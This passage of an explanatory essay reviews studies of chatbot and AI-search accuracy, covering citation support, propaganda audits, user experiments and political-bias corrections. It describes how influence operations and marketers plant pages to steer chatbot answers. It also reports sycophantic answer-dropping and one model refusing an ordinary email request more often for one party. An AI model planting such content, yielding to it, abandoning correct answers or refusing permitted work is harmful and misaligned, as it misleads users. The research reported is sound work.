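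Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources an overview cited was largely independent of how well those sources supported its claims. A model can misreport a Reuters article as easily as it can a forum post. Improving the second step of retrieval therefore does not fix the fourth and fifth.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, September 2026) found a much worse result for health questions. The researchers searched Google with 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations. After correcting for their automatic checker's mistakes, they estimated that the cited page supported only 56.7% of the statements with a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% made a factual claim without citing anything. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and Google's overview advised keeping the child awake,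 which none of the cited pages recommended.

In the Washington University data, by contrast, 94.8% of health claims had support. The two figures differ partly because Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches, while the HealthBench questions were long and often complicated. Xu and colleagues also accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked for support in the pages attached to that statement. A true statement with the wrong link could therefore pass the first test but fail the second. Agnoli and colleagues also checked longer statements, which have more parts that could lack support.

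The stricter test better reflects what readers find when they click the link after a sentence to check it, while the looser one better shows whether the model made something up. Together, the results suggest that a small share of the claims in overviews are made up and a larger share are linked to the wrong page.

Agnoli and colleagues found that 17.6% of Google's overviews for questions they classed as high-risk, such as possible emergencies, had no sources, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions. This is worrying because readers have more reason to check the answers to high-risk questions. Overviews without sources also tended to answer longer questions.

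Citation support is also different from truth. When Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against the doctors' scoring guides, they found that accuracy was unrelated to whether the cited pages supported the statements. A model may have learned in training that regular ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril, state this correctly, and then cite a page that never mentions it. It may also faithfully summarise a page that is wrong. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. The completeness score is somewhat unfair to Google, because the guides sometimes reward asking the patient for more details, which an overview can't do as a single block of text. The false or harmful claims are harder to excuse. For some questions the doctors had listed a specific one to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained it.

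### News and civic questions in 2026

Newer tests of chatbots give mixed results, which depend heavily on who chose the questions. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models had given it misinformation when it asked about fake images and false claims circulating online. Some did so even after Full Fact had published an article on the claim, which a search could in principle have found. A year earlier, Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) described Google Lens searches using stills from misleading videos that the charity had already checked. The AI summaries for at least ten of the videos failed to recognise that they were misleading.

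Those questions were hard, since fact-checkers work on claims that fool people. For a separate project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive topics.

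They did present outdated rules and figures as current, which matters when someone is asking about a benefit they may be entitled to. They also tended to give one answer for the whole United Kingdom where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. Both mistakes can happen even when a chatbot finds a genuine page and summarises it accurately, because the rule may have since changed or may apply somewhere else. When the same questions were repeated daily, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent over time in a handful of cases, which a single test cannot detect.

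Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The company stands to gain if developers believe they need its services. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on at least one of accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure combines a factual test with judgements about bias and sources, on which reasonable people differ. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, which is still a lot.

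Forum AI's accuracy scores also varied greatly between chatbots. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* gives them as 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. Other tests rank the chatbots differently. Claude Fable 5.2 leads AA-Omniscience, which tests expert knowledge without web search, and an earlier Claude had the lowest failure rate in an August 2025 audit of false news claims. Remembering facts, finding recent pages and resisting rumours seem to be separate skills, so a chatbot's rank on one is a poor guide to its rank on the others.

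### Pages written for chatbots to find

The failures so far are mostly accidents, but people also publish pages to change a chatbot's answers. This works best in a data void, where few reliable pages address a question and unreliable ones fill the search results.

A made-up news story creates its own data void. In 2025, a Russian influence operation that researchers call Storm-1516 spread a fake report that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The report imitated a Romanian news outlet and included an AI-generated recording of Grosu's voice. Journalists don't normally write about remarks that nobody made, so at first anyone searching for the remark would mainly find the fake report and copies of it.

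NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about the story. Six of them, Mistral, Claude, Pi, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity, repeated it as fact, and several linked to sites in the Pravda network, according to Euronews (2025). The network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Few people read them, but a search engine can still index them and pass them to a chatbot. Having many sites also helps to disguise the source, because a model that receives short passages from several of them may treat these as separate reports that agree, even if a person reading the full articles might notice that they had the same origin.

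The method was in use before the Pravda network became well known. In June 2024, *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) described an audit based on false stories from fake American local news sites created by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow. Chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their responses and cited the sites as if they were real newspapers.

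Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten chatbots in seven languages and found that they failed more often in Russian and Chinese, at rates above 50%, than in English. They counted both refusals and false claims as failures, so these rates can't be compared directly with those from audits that count only false claims. But data voids do depend partly on language, because a story may have a dozen careful articles about it in English and none in the language of the person asking.

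Companies can use the same opening to sell things. Marketers call this "generative engine optimisation", after search engine optimisation, the older practice of getting pages to the top of search results. For example, a firm that sells a little-known magnesium supplement can publish a page titled "Which magnesium supplement is best for sleep?", name its own brand in the first sentence, and add a comparison table in which the brand wins. Because retrieval looks for passages that match the question, the chatbot has a good chance of selecting that page. If no independent tester has reviewed the product, the firm's page may be the only detailed one.

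Sources with an interest in the subject can skew an answer even when they contain nothing false. When the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle asked Gemini what Nvidia was famous for, half of the sources Gemini gave were from Nvidia, according to the EBU. The answer called the company's graphics cards the "leading choice for gamers", and Deutsche Welle's journalists thought it read like a press release. Copilot called the 2026 World Cup a historic event for football using only FIFA, the tournament's organiser, as a source.

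These cases differ from sponsored recommendations because nobody had paid the company that runs the chatbot, though the result may look the same to the reader. The company has some reason to fight planted pages, because they make its product worse and bring in no money.

### NewsGuard's audits and their critics

NewsGuard has tested the leading chatbots repeatedly since 2024, which makes its audits the longest record of how they handle false news. In each audit, NewsGuard takes ten false claims that are spreading online and asks about each in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as a person who wants to spread it. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* sorts the responses by whether they debunk the claim, decline to judge it or repeat it. A response that repeats the claim counts as misinformation even if it adds a caution.

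The ten chatbots tested in NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over that year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that developers had given the chatbots web access and made them answer more often, which improved some answers but also spread more misinformation.

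The figures support both parts of that explanation. Since every response falls into one of three groups, the chatbots must have debunked 51% of the claims in 2024 and 65% in 2025. They corrected and repeated falsehoods more often because they no longer declined to answer.

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Declined to judge it | 31% | 0% |
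| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Repeated it, as a share of questions answered | 26% | 35% |

If the chatbots had answered every question in 2025 but their answers had been wrong as often as in 2024, the failure rate would have been 26%. By that estimate, about half of the rise came from fewer refusals and half from worse answers. Web search may not have caused the worse answers, because the chatbots had probably declined the hardest questions in 2024, and the ten false claims were different each time. Perplexity doesn't fit a simple explanation. It had been searching the web all along, yet The Decoder reports that it debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of those tested a year later.

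The samples are also small. Each audit asks a chatbot three questions about each of ten claims, so one answer changes its score by 3.3 percentage points. Claude's 10% in August 2025 means three failures and Gemini's 16.67% means five, a difference too small to rank them. For a long time NewsGuard published only the combined figure because, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the problem affects the whole industry. The small samples are another good reason. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims a little over 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The chatbots may have improved since the 35% result, or the ten new claims may have been easier.

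Critics rightly object that such audits use rare and hostile questions. Very few people ask a chatbot about a fabricated Moldovan insult, and fewer still ask it to help spread one, so a 35% failure rate is almost no guide to the average answer. Still, the EBU's journalists asked what ordinary audiences ask and found serious accuracy problems in 20% of answers. Full Fact's daily questions did not get any chatbot to repeat the main falsehoods. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, because it sells its ratings and its catalogue of false claims to customers that include AI companies.

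But NewsGuard asked neutrally whether Grosu had made the remark, and six of ten chatbots still got it wrong. Questions about rumours are not always rare, either. Euronews (2025) reports that researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, analysed 130,000 posts about the 12-day war between Israel and Iran that Grok published on the social network X during the conflict in June 2025. They estimated that around a third were replies to people asking it to verify something, and found that Grok struggled to analyse fake images and to check even facts that others had already confirmed. People ask a chatbot about a rumour when they have just seen it, usually before anyone has published a reliable page for the chatbot to find.

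## Chatbots and search engines in direct comparison

A search engine also helps little with a rumour that no reliable site has covered yet. Whether chatbots leave people worse informed depends on what the same people would have found and believed with a list of search results.

### False stories in chatbots, AI summaries and links

For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the American public broadcaster and NewsGuard put the same questions to chatbots and search engines. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled. Unlike in NewsGuard's own audits, they did not pose as people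 who wanted to spread the story.

In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude the 30 questions, all with web access. NPR entered the same questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. NPR graded the links from all four search engines and the AI summaries from all but Yandex, which rarely produced any.

NPR checked whether each chatbot answer and summary began with a correct yes or no or immediately rejected the false premise, whether it accurately examined the premise or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. Answers that met all three criteria were rated "debunk", those that met none were rated "fail", and the rest were rated "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise of the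 monastery question.

Some of the other answers were partly useful. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It added in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. NPR reasonably did not count this as a debunk, since many readers would have stopped before then.

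A page of links has no opening sentence and reaches no conclusion, so NPR could not grade it the same way. Instead, NPR marked the first page of links as a failure if the only relevant results uncritically repeated the false story. To compare the chatbots and summaries with the links, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the story at all. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the links, and the summaries failed more often.

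The standard for links is generous. A page of results passes even if only the tenth link is good, although few people read that far. An article can also count as relevant if it gives background on the people involved without mentioning the false story. The chatbots still did better than the links, which makes their lead more convincing. The summaries' poor result is harder to interpret, because if eight links repeat a false story and two correct it, the page passes but a summary that follows the majority fails.

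Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half, so Bing's result is based on at most 14 answers. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them.

Google spokesperson Davis Thompson objected to the method, saying that many of the "so-called 'failed' responses" gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare". The first objection partly applies to the debunking rates, because muddled answers did not count as debunkings. It applies less to the comparison with links, which counted only complete failures, and NPR found that summaries seldom gave mixed answers. The second objection is fair, because fifteen propaganda stories are a small and unusual sample. The results are a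 poor guide to how chatbots and search engines compare on topics such as tariffs or painkillers.

The chatbots and the links pointed to state-controlled or state-aligned media at similar rates, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they assessed their sources rather than from finding better ones. For example, when asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Bad sources may still have done some harm, since Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded.

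NPR tested only in English. When NewsGuard asked about the same petition in Mandarin, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek relied on the Russian state outlet Sputnik to claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed it. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a separate audit of pro-China falsehoods, in which ten Western chatbots failed to debunk the falsehoods 24% of the time and seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time. The Chinese chatbots did worse mainly because they often declined to answer.

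### What people know afterwards

People can misread a good answer or recognize a bad one, so several researchers have tested users directly. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 people in the UK to use a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy, researched two of the four topics, and then rated the statements again.

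Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by almost the same amount. On the study's statistical scale, researching a topic had an effect of 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that by 0.02. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search engines to about 50% more effective, but the two were most likely about equally effective. Chatbot users were a little faster, averaging 17.9 minutes against 19.8 for search engine users.

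In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction made a measurable difference to what people believed afterwards. This is reassuring, but the sessions were short and the model is old. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body behind the research, warns that models are becoming more persuasive.

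Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, got a similar result in the United States. They randomly assigned people to answer questions about crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or without help. The ChatGPT users learned more than those without help and were confident in what they had learned, but they didn't differ much from the Google users in learning or confidence.

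One would expect chatbots and search engines to tie on these subjects. People have written about vaccines and crime rates for decades, so both a model's training text and the web contain plenty of reliable material. The chatbots that Luettgau and colleagues used also had no web search, so newly planted false pages could not mislead them.

In an early experiment on shopping questions, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people who used a search tool built on a language model were generally quick and accurate. But the great majority of those who made any mistake made one on the same question, which the researchers had deliberately made difficult.

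*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) tested how AI assistants affect people's answers to questions about videos. A helpful assistant raised accuracy by up to 35 percentage points and saved people up to a quarter of their time. A deceptive one lowered accuracy by 29.1 points for short videos and 32.5 for long ones, largely because people relied on it instead of watching the video. Assuming the largest gain, an assistant would have to be wrong about half the time before people did better without it. A chatbot can therefore leave its users better informed on average but badly misled on the questions it gets wrong.

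Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, tested the effect of a wrong AI summary on health searches. They asked 261 people one of three questions: whether antioxidants help with female infertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction (a stretching treatment) helps with lower back pain. One group saw only ordinary search links. A second also saw a summary that the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer. A third had the links, the wrong summary and a chatbot that taught them how to judge sources but did not answer the question.

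| | Links only | Links and wrong summary | Links, wrong summary and coaching chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

The wrong summary lowered people's accuracy by 23 percentage points but barely reduced their confidence. The correct links were still on the page, but over a third of the people who saw only the summary and links opened none of them. The researchers made the summary wrong on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often Google's summaries are wrong.

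Coaching did not clearly help. Almost everyone in the third group used the chatbot, for an average of about three minutes, but they then opened fewer pages. One participant complained, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you".

Links did not guarantee a right answer either. Across all three groups, 89.4% of people were right about melatonin, which does help with jet lag, but only 41.7% were right about antioxidants and 32.6% about traction, neither of which helps. Both of those scores are below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Search results with only a "yes" answer were about twice as common as those with only a "no", and people who chose between the two kinds clicked on "yes" 97% of the time. Because pages about a treatment tend to recommend it, a search engine can mislead people even when no single page is at fault.

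A chatbot with good sources can inform people better than the usual reading material. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot on California's official voter guide for the November 2024 referendums and randomly assigned voters to use either the chatbot or an ordinary digital guide. Voters with the chatbot answered detailed questions better and were less overconfident. The study compared the chatbot with a guide, not a search engine, so it mainly supports using chatbots with a small, trustworthy set of documents.

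People may learn more from doing their own searches than from using a chatbot, even when the chatbot helps them at the time. *Althea* (2026) tested a fact-checking chatbot with 961 people. At a follow-up session, people who had done their own searches judged 77.1% of claims correctly, compared with about 58% for the two groups that had used versions of the chatbot and 49.3% for a control group. The chatbot users' confidence was high in the first session but had fallen to the control group's level by the follow-up. However, only 45.8% of the searchers completed the follow-up, compared with roughly 70% to 75% of the chatbot users. Those who returned may have been the most diligent searchers, so the real advantage of searching is probably smaller.

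### Why good medical models did not help their users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the University of Oxford, reports the largest gap between the knowledge a model contains and what its user learns. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them descriptions of medical situations, ten in all. Participants had to say what condition might be causing the symptoms and what the patient should do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

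When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either task.

Users often left out symptoms that a doctor would have asked about, and the models did not reliably prompt for them. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar terms, but one got advice from the model to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Even when a model's answer included a relevant condition, it often included wrong ones too, and users did not know which to pick.

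In the ibuprofen example, someone who asks which painkiller is best for a sore back can easily leave out the most important fact, that they take lisinopril. A pharmacist would probably ask about other medicines. A model that passes a pharmacy exam may still give the wrong advice, because exam questions include all the facts needed to answer them and users' questions may not.

The models in the Oxford study are now old, and the participants were acting out an illness they did not have. A newer model that asks more questions before answering might close part of the gap. Developers would have to test this with people, because exam scores were already high in this study and cannot show whether the gap has narrowed.

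### Whether people open the sources

Readers could guard against wrong answers by opening the cited pages, but they seldom do. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of the adults' Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a page with an overview (26% of visits) than after seeing one without (16%).

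These differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the wording and length of the search and for each person's habits. The study still cannot show that the overviews caused the differences, because Google may show overviews for the kind of question that needs no further reading. The researchers also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced an overview, so some users may have seen a different page in March.

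Because people rarely click on the sources, few will notice the claims in Google's overviews that the cited pages don't support. But people don't seem to check ordinary search results carefully either. In most of those searches they clicked on none of the results, and some of Bink's participants said they had taken their answer from the short extracts under the links.

For the few users who clicked, the sources linked in the overviews were not noticeably worse than those in ordinary results. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which uses the same browsing data, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together made up 15% of the sources in the overviews and 17% of those in ordinary results. Government sites made up 6% of the sources in the overviews and 2% in ordinary results.

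In Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the institute's yearly survey of news audiences, reported that about 4% of people in 27 countries say they often or always click through from chatbots to news sources, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. These are shares of everyone surveyed, including people who never get news from a chatbot. Only about 10% of people in the wider survey had used one for news in the past week, so the 4% could represent a large minority of regular users. The figures are also self-reported, and people may misremember their behaviour or want to present it in a good light.

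### Whether trust follows accuracy

Surveys show that people who use chatbots tend to trust them. Ross Arguedas said that trust in news from chatbots was low among the public as a whole but quite high among people who used them for news. About a third of these users also asked chatbots to help them judge other news sources. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that three in ten US adults thought chatbots helped keep them informed, while 5% thought chatbots made them less informed.

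That might mean users have learned from experience that chatbots are reliable, or simply that people who distrust chatbots don't use them. But users can only learn from mistakes they notice. Forman-Katz, Liedke and colleagues report in *The Briefing* that among Americans who get news from chatbots, 59% of those under 30 at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people may use chatbots for riskier questions, or they may be better at spotting errors, but a survey of what people noticed can't show which.

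The experimental evidence is clearer but discouraging. Bink's participants were about as confident with a wrong summary as without one. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), where people could check a chatbot's answers, those who trusted it more were less accurate when it was wrong. Familiarity with chatbots also made people less accurate in those cases, while people who found the chatbot difficult to use did better. Experience may make people more comfortable with a chatbot but no better at catching its mistakes.

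Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that many people said they verified AI answers in search, especially on health and politics. This need not contradict the 1% of visits in which people clicked on a cited source, since they may check only important answers or use another search to do so. But some people who plan to check an answer may not do it.

### Asking the chatbot to look again

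Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, suggests a check that takes less work than reading every source. He told NPR that after the first answer he asks the chatbot to take a "second whack" at the question by looking at the evidence and sources and summarising them. The second answer is usually better.

In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield compares the first answer to finding one's way around a subject. The follow-up gives the model more time and material, and points it to the part of the question that matters. He suggests that people who need a good answer can skip reading the first one.

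The wording of the follow-up matters. *Is the LLM response wrong* (Willison, 2025) describes one of Caulfield's examples, which asked for "the evidence for and against" a photograph being a real picture of a woman named Shirley Slade. Google's AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, began its reply without taking a side, went through the evidence, and concluded that the photograph was a fake. A small test described in Caulfield's *The End(s) of Argument* found "Are you sure?" to be a bad follow-up. That question expresses doubt but gives the model nothing to look for, and a model prone to sycophancy may drop a correct answer just to agree with the user.

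A good follow-up to the painkiller question would be, "What is the evidence for and against taking ibuprofen regularly with lisinopril, and where does it come from?" Asking it takes a few seconds and might bring up the kidney risk that the first answer left out.

Caulfield based his advice on his own trials, not a randomised experiment, so nobody knows how many errors it catches. It fits Kalai and colleagues' finding that a model that is guessing tends to give different answers when asked twice. The advice will help less in a data void, where a second search is likely to find the same bad pages. It also can't supply a symptom or medicine that the user never mentioned.

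## How developers correct political slant and test their own work

Asking a chatbot for the evidence on both sides also works for political questions, but only users who suspect that the first answer was slanted will think to do it. An answer about raising the minimum wage can be accurate in every sentence and still favour one side, for instance by giving four arguments for the rise and one against, so checking its facts would not reveal the slant. Researchers in Munich were studying political bias in ChatGPT by January 2023, two months after its release, according to the American think tank Brookings. Developers now try to train slant out of their models, and some publish scores for how well they have done it.

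### Where slant comes from

Slant begins with the training text. Writers who say "undocumented immigrants" usually make different arguments from writers who say "illegal aliens", and a model trained on more text from the first group will tend to reproduce its words and arguments. The people who write news articles, academic papers and long forum posts are not representative of voters, so a model can become slanted without anyone intending it. Developers' filters can add to the slant, since a filter against abusive language may remove more text from one side than the other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that no company's model is fully balanced in every reply, and pointed to what models learn from their training data.

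Post-training can then turn a small preference among raters into a much larger one in the chatbot. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a left-leaning or a right-leaning answer, and raters prefer the left-leaning one 55% of the time. A common version of the training method multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by (55/45)^(1/β), where β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 7.4, and the model writes the left-leaning answer 88% of the time. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly and may stop well short of 88%.

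Written policies are another source of slant. Developers have rules about hate speech, misinformation and election material, and even a neutrally worded rule can lead to more refusals for one side. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a website largely run by AI models, includes a possible example. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined a request for an email involving a Republican neighbour seven times out of ten, but declined the Democratic version only once. One pair of requests can't show how common this is, or whether a policy caused it.

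### What each correction can reach

Changing the training text is the most fundamental correction, because it affects the words and arguments a model uses before anyone has corrected it. It is also slow and expensive, since the developer must retrain the model to see the full effect. Nobody knows what a balanced collection of text would contain. Equal amounts from each American party would still be lopsided for a reader in France, and removing a slanted magazine also removes the facts it reported.

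Developers can more easily change the rubric that raters follow in post-training. OpenAI takes its standard from the Model Spec, its public rulebook. Under a principle called "Seeking the Truth Together", ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. Someone who asks whether to raise the minimum wage should get the main arguments on both sides, while someone who asks for a debate speech in favour should get a one-sided speech. A rubric works well on faults that a rater can see in a single answer, such as a loaded word or a missing argument, but less well on a pattern spread over thousands of answers, such as a slightly warmer tone toward one party's politicians.

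Anthropic also uses what it calls character training. It writes first-person descriptions of the character it wants and rewards the model for answers that fit them more closely. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the political traits the company has used since early 2024. One is to try to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to "acknowledge and respect the importance of traditional values and institutions" alongside more progressive views. The list has no matching trait about respecting progressive views alongside traditional ones, which suggests that Anthropic expected an uncorrected model to lean left.

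The traits can conflict with one another. In one, Anthropic instructs the model not to write rhetoric that could "unduly" change people's political views or serve as political advertising. Yet in its own test, Anthropic asks for persuasive political essays and counts a refusal against the model. Whether the model can satisfy both depends largely on how it interprets "unduly".

A more serious doubt is whether character training carries over to situations unlike those used in training. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that training meant to make models behave as intended often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that has learned to be balanced when asked about gun control might still show a political slant when it writes a crime story or summarises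 a long report on policing.

Other results are more hopeful. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training a model on examples of good behaviour was often not enough, but that teaching it to explain why some actions were better than others improved its behaviour in a wider range of situations. OpenAI reported broad improvements after it trained a model on realistic scenarios that called for traits such as truthfulness. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated that experiment in *Beneficial Trait RL* with openly available models and got the same effect on one of them, but much weaker effects on others. They suspect that their training material was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. None of these experiments was specifically about political slant, so it is still unclear how well even-handedness would carry over to new situations.

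The system prompt is the quickest tool for correcting political slant. In its system prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise. The company reports that such instructions can make a substantial difference, though they are not foolproof. Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors also found that a small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

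But Anthropic's system prompt covers only its own apps, and the company does not require businesses that rent the model to follow its standards of balance. An app and a rented model can answer very differently. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that when researchers used the interface for businesses to ask GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to choose candidates in American elections, both models usually named one, while the ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question. An owner can also use a system prompt to introduce a slant, as the changes to Grok's instructions have shown.

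These tools give developers little control over which pages a web search returns, so a model with no slant of its own may still write a one-sided summary if those pages are slanted.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics drawn from party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. For the US border with Mexico, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal version includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins, "Our country is being invaded".

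The test looks for five kinds of bias:

- User invalidation, where the answer dismisses the user's view on political grounds, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation, where the answer takes up the user's political anger and adds to it.
- Personal political expression, where the model presents a political opinion as its own.
- Asymmetric coverage, where the answer stresses one side or omits another although the user did not ask for a one-sided answer.
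- Political refusal, where the model declines a political question without a reason that the Model Spec accepts.

OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking, one of the models being tested, to grade each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The company also wrote reference answers it considered objective and used them to check the grader.

The two GPT-5 models in the test had bias scores about 30% lower than the earlier models, whose scores were already low. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and 30% of those is about 0.04 and 0.03 on a scale that runs to 1. A score of zero was never realistic, however, since even OpenAI's reference answers did not get one.

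The models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, mostly by offering opinions as their own, covering one side more fully or escalating the user's language. They rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user's view. This looks much like sycophancy, since the answers followed the tone of the question. But in every family of models, strongly charged liberal questions moved the answers more than strongly charged conservative ones did. Sycophancy alone would not produce that difference, so some underlying political lean probably contributed.

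OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result that its critics could use. The test still measures distance from the company's own idea of objectivity, because OpenAI wrote the questions, the reference answers and the rubric. The rubric also applies to one answer at a time. If GPT-5 shares a slant with the model it is grading, it may grade a slanted answer as neutral.

### One answer in ten thousand

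OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. The figure is low partly because most people who use ChatGPT are not asking about politics. The total includes recipes, cover letters and computer code, which gave the model little chance to be biased.

The rate among political answers is the overall rate divided by the political share of traffic. If 2% of responses were political, the rate among them could be as high as 0.01/2, or 0.5%, which is one in 200. OpenAI's post does not give the political share for ChatGPT. For Claude, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that 5.75% of those in the United States touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were the same, the upper limit would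 be about 0.17%, or one in 575.

Either rate would still be low. But a chatbot's overall bias rate can also change when the model hasn't. On Election Day in November 2026, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If a chatbot's bias rate on political questions stayed the same while their share of traffic rose from 5.75% to 10%, its overall bias rate would rise by 74%. The overall rate would fall again when people asked fewer political questions, as in a quiet summer, and the company could report that as an improvement.

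OpenAI's post also does not state what score counts as a "sign" of bias. Even the reference answers scored above zero, so the cut-off must be higher than that, but a strict cut-off and a lax one could give very different percentages. OpenAI reasonably attributes the low figure partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions, but this means the figure depends as much on what users ask as on how ChatGPT answers.

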